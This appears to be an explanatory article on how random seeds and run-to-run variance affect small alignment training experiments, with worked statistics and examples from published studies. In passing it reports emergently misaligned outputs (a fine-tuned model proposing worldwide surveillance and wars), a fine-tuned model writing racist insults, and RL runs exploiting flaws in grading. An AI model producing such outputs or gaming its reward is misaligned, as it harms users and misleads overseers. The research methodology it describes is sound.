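# Random seeds and run-to-run variance in small alignment training experiments

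## What a random seed changes in a training run

A random seed is the number that starts a program's pseudo-random generator, the routine behind every "random" choice the program makes. The generator's output looks random, but the same seed always gives the same sequence of numbers on the same machine with the same software. A training program uses that sequence to pick starting values for new weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and to shuffle the training examples. Changing only the seed produces a different model. A run is one complete execution of a training procedure, ending in one trained model, and two runs of the same procedure can produce models that behave differently.

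Random seeds matter for AI alignment, the field that studies whether AI systems do what their developers intend, because much of its evidence comes from small training experiments. A researcher might train one copy of a language model on code with security holes and another on clean code, then compare how often each gives harmful answers. Each condition, with all its runs, is an arm of the experiment. If each arm has only one run, the gap between the two models combines the effect of the data with any difference caused by the seeds.

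### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and judge models

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. Its developer first pretrains it on a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of prompts, each paired with the answer the researcher wants. The training program takes a handful of examples, called a batch, and computes the loss, which is high when the model gives the wanted answers low probability. It then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change with each weight, adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and moves on to the next batch.

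Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so small projects often train a low-rank adapter instead. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method, which freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it. A layer with input x then computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many.

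In reinforcement learning, the program samples answers (rollouts) from the model itself instead of using example answers. It scores them with a reward, such as whether code passes its tests, and shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The training data therefore change as the model changes.

Researchers often measure the result by asking the trained model open-ended questions and having a second language model, the judge, grade each answer. A reader's comment on *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a 2025 post by researchers who had found that training on insecure code could make a model broadly misaligned, gives an example. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model proposed worldwide surveillance and several wars, and the judge scored the answer 98.9 for coherence and 8.9 for alignment. The model's overall score is the share of its answers graded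 below some cut-off.

### Where chance enters one run

When a team fine-tunes an open model with LoRA for one epoch on 6,000 examples of insecure code, chance plays a role before training starts. Someone has another model write the examples or picks them from a larger pool, and a second attempt would produce a different set.

Next the program creates the adapter. Hu and colleagues set B to zero and fill A with random draws from a normal distribution. The product BA is then zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original, whatever the seed. Runs with different seeds diverge at the first update. While B is zero, the gradient for A is also zero, and the gradient for B depends on Ax, the input multiplied by the random matrix. A therefore determines which input features the layer can first learn to treat differently.

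The seed also sets the order of the training examples. With four examples per batch, the program makes 1,500 updates, each starting from the weights left by the previous one, so a different order produces different final weights. Many recipes add dropout, which sets a random selection of values inside the network to zero at each step. In reinforcement learning, the rollouts are also sampled randomly. If one run samples a trick that exploits a flaw in the grading early on and another does not, the two models go on to learn from different answers.

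The least visible source of variation is the hardware's arithmetic. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that computers round nearly every result, so the order of additions matters. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0. Subtracting first gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the partial sums in an order that depends on the hardware and sometimes varies from one execution to the next. The errors are tiny. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured a 0.003% change in one operation's output.

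### What a fixed seed holds constant

A seed governs the draws that pass through the pseudo-random generator, and nothing else.

| Where chance enters | Does a fixed seed hold it constant? |
|---|---|
| Choice or generation of training examples | Only if the seed also covers the program that made them; otherwise the team must save the file |
| Starting weights of the adapter | Yes, on the same software and type of device |
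| Data order | Yes, if the number of parallel workers also stays the same |
| Dropout | Yes, on the same software and type of device |
| Rollouts in reinforcement learning | Partly: the random draws repeat, but rounding can shift the probabilities behind them |
| Order of additions on the GPU | No |

The conditions in the table are easy to break. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for a widely used training library, warns that identical seeds may give different results across releases and platforms. Donaghy and colleagues note that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different random sequences from the same seed. To let outsiders replay any step of their model's training bit for bit on other hardware, they had to replace the random generator and fix the order of additions in every sum.

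*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on models of 400 million parameters (weights). The program sets the seed before it builds the model, uses a separate generator for batch order, and switches off dropout in the adapter. Two runs with the same seed still did not match bit for bit. The library's deterministic mode, which rules out the operations that vary, made runs repeat exactly and added no overhead at that scale. Training in this mode diverged from the default within the first steps, but there is no reason to treat its result as more correct.

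Reinforcement learning makes this worse because one program generates the rollouts and another computes the updates. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) points out that when the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token, training no longer optimizes the objective the researcher specified. Evaluation is also affected. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes trained models that give different answers to the same prompt on different GPUs or at different batch sizes, even when the program always picks the most probable token.

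### Repeatable and representative

Fixing the seed is still good practice because it lets the researcher repeat and inspect a run that does something odd, and lets other people check that the published code produced the published number. But a single seed doesn't show what the recipe usually does. Benureau and Rougier (2017), in *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate*, illustrate this with a program that takes ten random steps, each +1 or −1. On the versions of Python they used, seed 439 always gives ten steps of +1, which a fair random walk does on average once in 1,024 tries. Someone who had seen only seed 439 would reasonably conclude that every step is always +1.

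A fixed seed can make an unrepresentative result reproducible. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) gives the example of a researcher whose runs mostly score between 91% and 94% on a test, except for one at 74%. If the script fixes the seed from that run, rerunning it will produce 74% again. Using one seed for both arms of an experiment doesn't solve this problem. Both arms then start from the same adapter, but the effect of the training data may depend on that adapter.

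### Describing the spread

Suppose a team trains one arm of an experiment five times, changing only the seed, and the five models give harmful answers to 17%, 28%, 15%, 21% and 19% of the test questions. The mean is 20%.

The standard deviation measures how far a typical run lies from the mean. The five scores differ from the mean by −3, 8, −5, 1 and −1 points. The squares of these differences add up to 100, and dividing by 4, one less than the number of runs, gives a between-run variance of 25. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or 5 percentage points.

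The standard error describes how uncertain the mean is. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. With a standard deviation of 5 points and five runs, it is 5/√5, or about 2.2 points. With twenty runs it would fall to about 1.1, but the standard deviation would stay near 5 because extra runs do not reduce the variation between runs.

A 95% confidence interval extends from the mean by a multiple of the standard error in both directions. For five runs whose scores roughly follow a bell curve, the multiple is 2.78, which gives an interval of 13.8% to 26.2%. If the team repeated the five-run experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the recipe's true mean.

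The standard deviation between runs can't be estimated from a single run, because the formula divides by the number of runs minus one, which is zero. A team that had trained only one model would have reported 28% if it was the second model or 15% if it was the third, with no sign that the other result was possible. The error bar that papers often print beside a single run usually reflects the limited number of answers sampled from that one model, which is separate from the variation between runs.

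### How a tiny difference grows

Fixing one source of randomness can leave nearly all the variation between runs in place. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) reports an example using BERT, an earlier language model, on a small task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The experiment crossed 25 seeds for the starting weights of the final layer with 25 seeds for data order, giving 625 runs. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 points across all runs. The standard deviation was still 6.6 points on average among runs that shared the same starting weights, and 6.7 among runs that shared the same data order.

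Summers and Dinneen found that rounding differences alone can make training runs vary almost as much as new starting weights do. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 100 times for each source of randomness. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.23 points with new starting weights, and 0.22 points when every seed was fixed and only the rounding in the low-level GPU library varied.

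Researchers changed one first-layer weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and compared the resulting model with the original. Their accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. By the end of training the accuracies were close again, at 90.12% and 90.0%. However, across 100 such one-bit changes, pairs of finished models disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, almost as much as the 10.7% when all sources of randomness varied at once. The difference grows because slightly different weights give a slightly different gradient, which makes the weights differ more at the next step. It stayed negligible in a linear model, which has no hidden layers, but reappeared with one hidden layer.

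Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so results from networks trained from random weights may not carry over to it. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network at a chosen point in training, slightly changed one copy's weights, and then trained both copies identically. At the very start of training, changing a single weight reliably made the copies diverge. Only 0.5% of the way in, the same change had much less effect. Pretrained networks were more stable by orders of magnitude, although for some language tasks more pretraining made fine-tuning less stable. In a real run, each batch also introduces a new small change, whereas this experiment made only one. When Summers and Dinneen trained identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and used different seeds after that, the final results varied nearly as much as when the seeds differed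 from the start.

The most recent evidence comes from language models. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of a small model by about one part in 100,000 during pretraining and continued both versions on the same batches. After 200 steps, the two versions disagreed on the most probable next token in 35.7% of cases, while the loss was almost unchanged. They made this change at a sensitive point in training, and the same change made later had very little effect. Their test on an existing open model of about 1.5 billion parameters is probably a better guide to fine-tuning. In that test, the versions disagreed on only 2.3% of tokens, but about a third of the texts they generated differed, because one changed token alters the context for all the tokens after it. These differences don't measure changes in behavior, since a reworded answer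 can be just as harmless as the original, but they do show differences that would have been hard to see from the loss curve.

All of these experiments kept the dataset fixed. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) also resampled the data, which was the largest source of variance in its tests. Starting weights generally contributed less than half as much. If a team generates its insecure code once and then trains with five seeds, the spread across those runs doesn't include the variance from resampling the data.

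### Why short projects train once

Money is the obvious reason to train only one model per setup. *Open problems in emergent misalignment* put the price of one insecure-code run on GPT-4o, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, at about $32 in 2025. At that price, an experiment with two arms costs $64 with one run per arm and $320 with five. Few projects stop at two arms, and five runs for each of ten datasets and controls would cost $1,600, which is a lot for a student or a volunteer. The post still recommends training at least a couple of models for every setup.

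Smaller models are much cheaper to train. Alderete and colleagues spent $88.60 on their entire project, including pilots. Their main experiment trained more than a hundred models, with up to 15 seeds per condition, and took 45 GPU-hours. At the project's average rate, that cost about $37, close to the price of a single GPT-4o run. But a smaller model may not show the behavior being studied, and the 2025 post reports that emergent misalignment was strongest in GPT-4o.

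Limited hardware and deadlines also discourage people from repeating runs. One commenter under that post was planning experiments around an 80-gigabyte GPU that a friend was lending them for a few weeks. If a run takes six hours on the only machine available, ten runs take two and a half days, and a bug found afterwards means repeating all of them. When a submission is due in a few days, most people would rather use those hours to test a new condition than to repeat an old one.

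## Variation between runs and variation between answers

A team that trains only one model per arm can still report an error bar. If 80 of 400 graded answers from a model are misaligned, the team can correctly report a rate of 20%, plus or minus 4 points. But that margin only covers how much the rate would vary if the team sampled another 400 answers from the same model. The rate could change much more with a second training run.

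### The two parts of the error

Suppose a team trains R runs of one recipe and grades n answers from each. An answer counts as 1 if it is misaligned and 0 otherwise, and the team averages all R × n of them. Each run has an underlying rate, which is the share of misaligned answers it would give over an unlimited number of tries. If the runs are independent of each other, and so are the answers within each run, then

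variance of the mean = (between-run variance) / R + (sampling variance of one answer) / (R × n)

The between-run variance measures how much the underlying rates differ from run to run. All n answers from a run share the same underlying rate, so these differences can only be averaged out by training more runs, not by grading more answers from each one. The sampling variance of one answer measures how much a single grade of 0 or 1 varies around the rate of the model that gave the answer. This variation is independent for each answer, so its effect shrinks as the total number of answers grows. For yes-or-no grades, the sampling variance is p(1 − p), where p is the rate. At a rate of 20%, that is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

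Suppose one run has 400 answers and earlier experiments put the between-run standard deviation at 8 percentage points. The sampling variance is 0.16/400 = 0.0004, so the standard error from sampling is 0.02, or 2 points. Multiplying by 1.96, the usual factor for a 95% interval, gives the ±4 points that the team printed. The between-run variance is 0.08² = 0.0064, sixteen times as large. The two sum to 0.0068, which gives a standard error of about 8.2 points and a margin of about ±16. Including the between-run variance therefore widens the interval from 16–24% to 4–36%.

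More answers can't close that gap. The table keeps the same 20% rate and 8-point standard deviation and changes only the design.

| Runs | Answers per run | Total answers | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | ±16.2 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | ±15.7 |
| 5 | 80 | 400 | ±8.0 |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | ±7.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | ±5.3 |

Collecting ten times as many answers from one model narrows the margin by half a point, while spreading the original 400 answers over five models cuts the margin in half. These margins assume that the 8-point spread between runs is known. A team that had to estimate the spread from its own five runs would use the larger multiple of 2.78, giving a margin of about ±11 points for five runs of 80 answers.

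The naive error bar is most misleading when a team compares two arms. Suppose two recipes have the same true rate of 20%, and a team trains each once and grades 400 answers from each model. If the team counts only sampling variance, it will call any gap above about 5.5 points statistically significant. With a between-run standard deviation of 8 points in both arms, a gap that large appears about 63% of the time, while the test's intended false positive rate is 5%.

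*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a paper on a competition entry, reports that raising the number of training examples from 2,000 to 2,348 improved the test score by 0.010 with one seed. A 95% interval based on the test items, 0.001 to 0.020, excluded zero. The team then trained with the same recipe at four dataset sizes, using three new seeds. The average scores were 0.0397, 0.0403, 0.0407 and 0.0407, a spread of one test item in a thousand, and the best size was different for each seed.

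When a team has several runs, the spread of their scores includes both kinds of chance. The five models in the earlier example, with scores from 15% to 28%, had a variance of 25 squared points. If each score came from 400 answers, sampling would account for about 4 of the 25, and the underlying rates would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If each came from only 64 answers, sampling alone would produce a variance of 25, and the scores of five identical models would vary just as widely. The interval computed from the five scores is valid either way, because it treats each run as one number. In the 64-answer case, however, the team should grade more answers before training more models.

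### The unit of replication

The unit of replication is what a researcher must repeat independently to test a claim. For a claim about a training recipe, that unit is the training run. Four hundred answers from one model are 400 observations of that model but only one observation of the recipe, so it is an error to treat them as 400 independent pieces of evidence about the recipe.

Biologists call this error pseudoreplication. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, give the example of a researcher who suspects that male mice have heavier brains than female mice. Weighing the brains of five males and five females once each gives ten data points. Weighing one male brain and one female brain five times each also gives ten, but the resulting p-value is meaningless because the study contains only one animal of each sex, and no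 statistical model can correct for that.

Lazic and colleagues also surveyed 200 papers on experiments that treated a parent animal and measured its offspring. The design resembles fine-tuning, where the researcher treats a model and measures its answers. Only 22% of the papers clearly replicated the correct unit, the treated parent. Another 46% counted offspring as if each had received the treatment separately, and 32% gave too little information to tell.

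To avoid the mistake, they distinguish the experimental unit, which the researcher assigns to a condition, from the observational unit, which the researcher measures. In a fine-tuning experiment, the run is the experimental unit and the answer is the observational unit. They add that the researcher must apply the treatment to each experimental unit separately. If someone puts a double dose of a drug into a shared water bottle, every animal in the cage gets the same error. Similarly, five runs trained on one generated file of insecure code share that file's quirks, so testing a claim about insecure code in general requires several files. Testing a claim about language models in general requires several base models, just as testing a claim that outbred mice are smarter than inbred ones requires several strains of each.

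The error is common enough in language model research that *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a methods paper for psychologists, lists it as a threat to validity. In its example, a researcher draws 1,000 completions from one model and analyzes them as 1,000 independent participants, which makes the confidence interval far too narrow.

Repeated measurements of one subject aren't always a mistake, though. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, a comment on the paper by Lazic and colleagues, argues that repeated measurements on one mouse raise the false-alarm rate if the claim is about a larger population. A company deciding whether to release a particular model wants to know about that model alone, so it needs more answers from that model, and the ±4 interval is the right one.

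The answers may be less independent than the formula assumes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that answers to the same prompt share its topic, difficulty and any other effect it has on the model. The study therefore averages all results for a prompt and its paraphrases before computing any uncertainty. For one of its measurements, treating every row as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. If a team's 400 answers are 50 replies to each of eight questions, they provide much less evidence about how the model handles open-ended questions than 400 independent answers would.

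*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) studies small game-playing agents, for which maps are the equivalent of a language model's questions. Its variance formula has an extra term for the difficulty of the maps, divided by the number of maps. This term applies to claims about new maps, but it drops out when every arm is tested on the same fixed set, because a hard map then lowers all the scores together. A separate term remains for the tendency of particular runs to do well on particular maps.

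### Testing one model five times and training five models

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of variation. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless datasets of instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds for five epochs (passes through the data), and saved the model after every epoch.

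The test used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories such as fraud, threats and dangerous medical advice. A separate model judged whether each reply gave real help with the request. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that the tested model fulfilled.

To see how repeatable the test was, the researchers ran it five times on the same model. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to 0.7. The scores varied between runs, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals, so a single run could have given an unusually high or low score. In one case, the same fine-tuned model scolded the user for a request to insult Asian students on one try and wrote the insults on another.

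Training five models per combination shows how much scores vary between runs. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most probable token, so differences among the five scores come from training. At 0.7 they come from both training and the random sampling of answers. The largest difference, apparently at 0.7, was for Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

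That 9-point gap equals about 40 of the 440 requests. If a single model with a score near 0.78 answered the requests repeatedly, its scores would have a standard deviation of at most about 2 points, so five tests would usually span less than 5 points. Variation between answers alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. The gap is, however, the widest of the twenty combinations of model, dataset and epoch.

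The main finding, that fine-tuning raised harmfulness well above the original model's level, held for every seed. Finer comparisons were less reliable. The Llama models' average score was always higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one model could have found the reverse. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than single runs of five models. They faced the same trade-off with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, where one training run cost $37.95 on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca, and repeated the training only on Alpaca.

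### Three seeds and five withdrawn conclusions

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe what happened when they measured between-run variance late in their project. They were fine-tuning open models to write their reasoning in Greek, so that Greek speakers could check it. They tested each version on 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, common sense and logic. The best of fifteen fine-tuned models had an accuracy score of 76.5, below the original model's 77.2. For several weeks they thought the training data was the problem, and they built five more datasets to fix it.

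Three training runs of one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, differing only in seed, scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range is 7.7 points and the standard deviation is 4.4. All three models answered the same questions, and the program always picked the most probable token, so neither the choice of questions nor random sampling of answers can explain the difference.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos would normally have quoted an error bar of ±3.4 points, which reflects how much the score would change with a different set of 1,000 questions. A between-run standard deviation of 4.4 points gives an interval of about ±8.6 points on the same 95% scale. The largest effect the project had estimated from a single pair of runs was 6.3 points. The others, from better data selection, new datasets and a changed training schedule, were smaller. Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew five conclusions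 they had already written down.

A bad choice of comparison had misled the researchers about one of those effects. They selected 15,607 training examples for signs of genuine reasoning, such as trying an approach and then correcting it, and expected this to gain more than 2 points over a random choice. When they later trained on 15,607 randomly chosen examples, the score was 69.0, compared with 69.5 for the selected ones.

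One accuracy effect survived when they treated each trained model as one observation. They had trained some models only on reasoning examples and others on reasoning examples followed by ordinary conversations. A single pair of these models differed by 6.3 points, which noise alone could explain. Across the whole project, however, the six reasoning-only models averaged 73.6 and the nine others averaged 66.7. Fewer than one in a thousand random reassignments of the fifteen models to the two groups would produce so large a gap. This 6.9-point gap is smaller than the 7.7 points between two seeds, but the evidence for it is much better because it rests on fifteen runs.

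They acknowledge that the fifteen models were left over from other experiments and had trained on different versions of the data, which weakens the result. A comparison limited to models that shared a version allowed only 16 reassignments, and the real assignment ranked second, a p-value of 0.125. An experiment designed for this comparison would have balanced the versions.

Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the noise, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the true standard deviation. Two scores are nearly equal and the third is far lower, which could mean that the recipe occasionally fails instead of varying evenly. The measurement covers one configuration of one model, a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. The researchers suspect that this design may amplify differences between seeds, but they didn't test a conventional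 model.

### A separate noise level for each metric

The same three Greek runs were much more alike in other respects. Their written reasoning was typically 132, 148 and 152 words long, and nearly all of it was in Greek each time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that these behaviors are stable across seeds, even though accuracy varies too much to be usable. They add that reasoning length is the better evidence, because the share of Greek is already at its ceiling and has little room to vary.

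Relative to its average, reasoning length varies between runs about as much as accuracy does, with a standard deviation of about 11 words, or 7% of the average, compared with 6% for accuracy. But fine-tuning shortened the reasoning by roughly 860 words, from about 1,010, which is around 80 times the standard deviation between runs. The 6.3-point accuracy effect was only 1.4 times its standard deviation. A metric is usable when the effect is large compared with the metric's noise, so a small change in reasoning length, say from 150 words to 140, would be as hard to establish as the accuracy differences were.

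Format-following was not stable across the three runs, in which 10%, 41% and 3% of answers lacked the requested final line. The run with 41% also had the low accuracy, so part of its lost accuracy may come from failing to follow the answer format. A project that used the noise in reasoning length to estimate the noise in format-following would badly underestimate its error.

Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several small models to write Nepali in Latin letters, with three seeds each, and tested them on 1,000 examples. Their paper, *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, reports two intervals for every difference. One comes from resampling the test examples with the trained models held fixed, and the other from the spread across seeds with the test held fixed.

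| Gemma-2-2B minus Qwen2.5-3B | Difference | 95% interval from test examples | 95% interval from seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF++: overlap between the model's text and a reference answer (higher is better) | −1.59 | −2.01 to −1.14 | −3.58 to 0.40 |
| Bits per byte: how improbable the model finds the reference answer (lower is better) | +0.0205 | 0.0168 to 0.0244 | 0.0142 to 0.0268 |

Gemma's text overlap score (chrF++) is clearly worse according to the interval from test examples, but the deficit could be zero according to the interval from seeds. Its deficit in bits per byte is clear under both intervals, because that score hardly changed from seed to seed. Both scores come from the same trained models, and they probably differ in stability because chrF++ depends on text the model writes, whereas bits per byte scores a fixed text. Most measures of misalignment also depend on text the model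 writes, so a steady loss is poor evidence that they are steady too.

In other cases, variation between answers, or between repeated evaluations of the same agent, is larger than variation between runs. Reveron-Fonseca trained agents with and without memory to find a ball in a small grid world, using 30 seeds for each design, and then replayed every saved agent three times without changing its weights. One common summary is a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent has acquired the task, based on whether its success rate passes a threshold at two checkpoints in a row. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance in that verdict, since an agent near the threshold can land on either side of it by luck. Reveron-Fonseca estimates that the verdict would need about ten times as many seeds as the final success rate to detect the same gap.

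For a metric like that, repeating the evaluation is the faster remedy, since replaying a run took about a minute and training one took five or six. Researchers may create the same problem when they turn a misalignment rate into a verdict, for instance by calling a model misaligned when more than 5% of its answers are.

### Evaluation seeds

The word "seed" can refer to either kind of variation. Training with a new seed produces a new model, while a new evaluation seed only changes which answers the program draws from an existing model. Averaging over evaluation seeds therefore reduces the variance from sampling but not the variance between runs.

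In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) studied evaluation seeds by testing nine published models 20 times each on mathematics problems. The standard deviations ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on two small competition sets of 30 and 40 problems, where each correct answer adds 3.3 and 2.5 points respectively. They recommend at least ten evaluation seeds for sets of this size.

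Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested many published models under uniform conditions. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.7 ± 4.8 on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition. Open-RS1, which other developers had trained from it with reinforcement learning, scored 28.9 ± 6.0. The ± is the standard deviation over ten evaluations of one finished model. They found that most models trained with reinforcement learning were not meaningfully better than their starting points, and concluded that reliable recipes for this training are still lacking.

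The data support the judgment about the models well, but the judgment about the recipes goes further than the data, because nobody retrained the models and a recipe's one published model may be unusually good or bad. Developers probably tend to publish their better runs, in which case the typical result of these recipes is no better than the table suggests. Apparent successes are also less certain, since another run of the same recipe might do worse.

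Evaluation seeds can miss a little or a lot of the variation between training runs. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports three runs of one training method that scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Resampling the answers of one of the paper's models typically moved its score by about 0.6 points. A reader who saw only 74.9% ± 0.6 points would have no reason to expect another run to score 31.1%.

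In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), by contrast, the standard deviation across three training runs was only 0.3 points. Redrawing answers from fixed models gave standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points, depending on the model and the test. The usual error bar would have been about right for that method.

An alignment experiment has also found little variation between runs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) fine-tuned a model five times on generated documents, drawing a new sample from the same pool each time, and graded 200 to 245 answers per run. The measured behavior occurred at similar rates across the runs, even though the spread included variation from both the training and the limited number of answers. The check covered only one setting, one model and an earlier version of the recipe, so it doesn't show that the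 study's other results, which come from single runs, would vary as little.

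## How much reinforcement learning results vary between seeds

In reinforcement learning a model trains on its own answers, so two runs that differ only in their seed soon train on different examples. Random differences early in a run can therefore change which examples the model learns from later.

### How an early success feeds on itself

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common reinforcement learning method for language models. For each prompt, the program samples a group of answers and assigns each one a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

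Suppose a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and each group has eight answers. In about 92% of groups, every answer fails. The rewards are then all equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. In nearly all the other groups, exactly one answer succeeds. Its advantage is about 2.5, against −0.35 for each of the others, so the update strongly reinforces whatever that answer did. If this raises the success rate to 5%, the next group has a 34% chance of containing a success, compared with 8% in a run that missed the first success.

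Over thousands of prompts, some of this luck averages out. Less of it averages out when one trick works on many prompts, because a run that finds the trick early improves on all of them. The same loop can also reinforce poor behavior. A model that earns moderate rewards for short answers early on will write fewer long ones, and so have fewer chances to discover that long answers score higher.

### Ten runs of one algorithm

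In the best-known demonstration of this noise, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm called TRPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated robotics task in which a two-legged body learns to run. They did ten runs that differed only in the seed, split them into two sets of five, and averaged the learning curves in each set. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two groups with its standard error, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

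The t-statistic and the p-value are both averages over the whole course of training, which is presumably why they don't match each other. In a single test on ten runs, a t of −9.09 would give a p-value of about 0.00002.

The strength of this evidence depends on how the runs were grouped. In describing the experiment, Henderson and colleagues say they split the trials into two sets of five, which can be done in 126 ways, but they don't say how they assigned the runs. Looking at the curves first and grouping the best five together will always produce a large gap. For example, if ten runs score 1 through 10, splitting them into 1–5 and 6–10 gives t = 5 and a p-value of about 0.001. If the split was random, the result was either a coincidence with a probability of roughly one in 600 or a sign that the test produces p-values that are too low with so few runs.

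The p-value therefore doesn't measure how often two arms of five unselected runs would differ this much. The experiment does show that such a gap is possible between two sets of five seeds. It also shows how much selecting runs can affect a result, which is probably the more useful lesson, since Henderson and colleagues report that papers at the time quite often picked the best few trials out of several.

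Their benchmark results are better evidence of the size of the noise. PPO, another algorithm, averaged 3,043 points on HalfCheetah with a 95% interval of 1,920 to 4,165, or about ±37%. On Hopper, a task with a one-legged body, it averaged 2,715 with an interval of 2,589 to 2,847, or about ±5%. The noise depended on the combination of algorithm and task, since a third algorithm, DDPG, had a much wider interval on Hopper, from 607 to 2,370.

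### A hundred runs on Atari

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) used far more runs to study Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which an algorithm gets only two to three hours of play per game. A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches an average human. Most papers had trained each algorithm three or five times, averaged the scores for each game, and reported the median of the 26 averages.

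Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times each on every game, for a total of 13,000 trained agents. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from each hundred to see what a paper with three, five or ten runs might have reported. Many published medians were far too high or too low. For example, the algorithm OTR scored higher than DER in the published results, but the larger sample suggests that DER may be better.

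DER also overtook a third algorithm, CURL, but mainly because of a difference in scoring rather than seeds. The CURL paper had reported the maximum over evaluations, while most papers reported performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by its maximum too, it did much better than CURL's published result.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" estimated that the median score on the Atari 100k benchmark needs 50 to 100 runs before its uncertainty is small. Even when one algorithm was truly 25% better than another, it took about 25 runs to detect the difference. Other benchmarks had similar problems. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, one algorithm had only a 40–50% chance of beating an earlier algorithm it was claimed to improve on.

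### The interquartile mean and the stratified bootstrap

Since few teams can do 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend statistics that give more reliable estimates from a handful. One is the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs and tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. The following invented example uses three games and four runs.

| Game | Scores in four runs | Average |
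|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 5.5 | 2.0 |

The mean of the twelve scores is 0.93, but it would be 0.57 if the run that scored 5.5 had scored 1.1. The median of the three game averages is 0.6, and it would still be 0.6 if the algorithm scored zero in every run of game A. To get the interquartile mean, we drop the three lowest scores (0.1, 0.2, 0.2) and the three highest (0.9, 1.0, 5.5), then average the remaining six, which gives 0.55. Changing 5.5 to 1.1 would not affect the interquartile mean, but zeros in every run of game A would lower it to 0.50.

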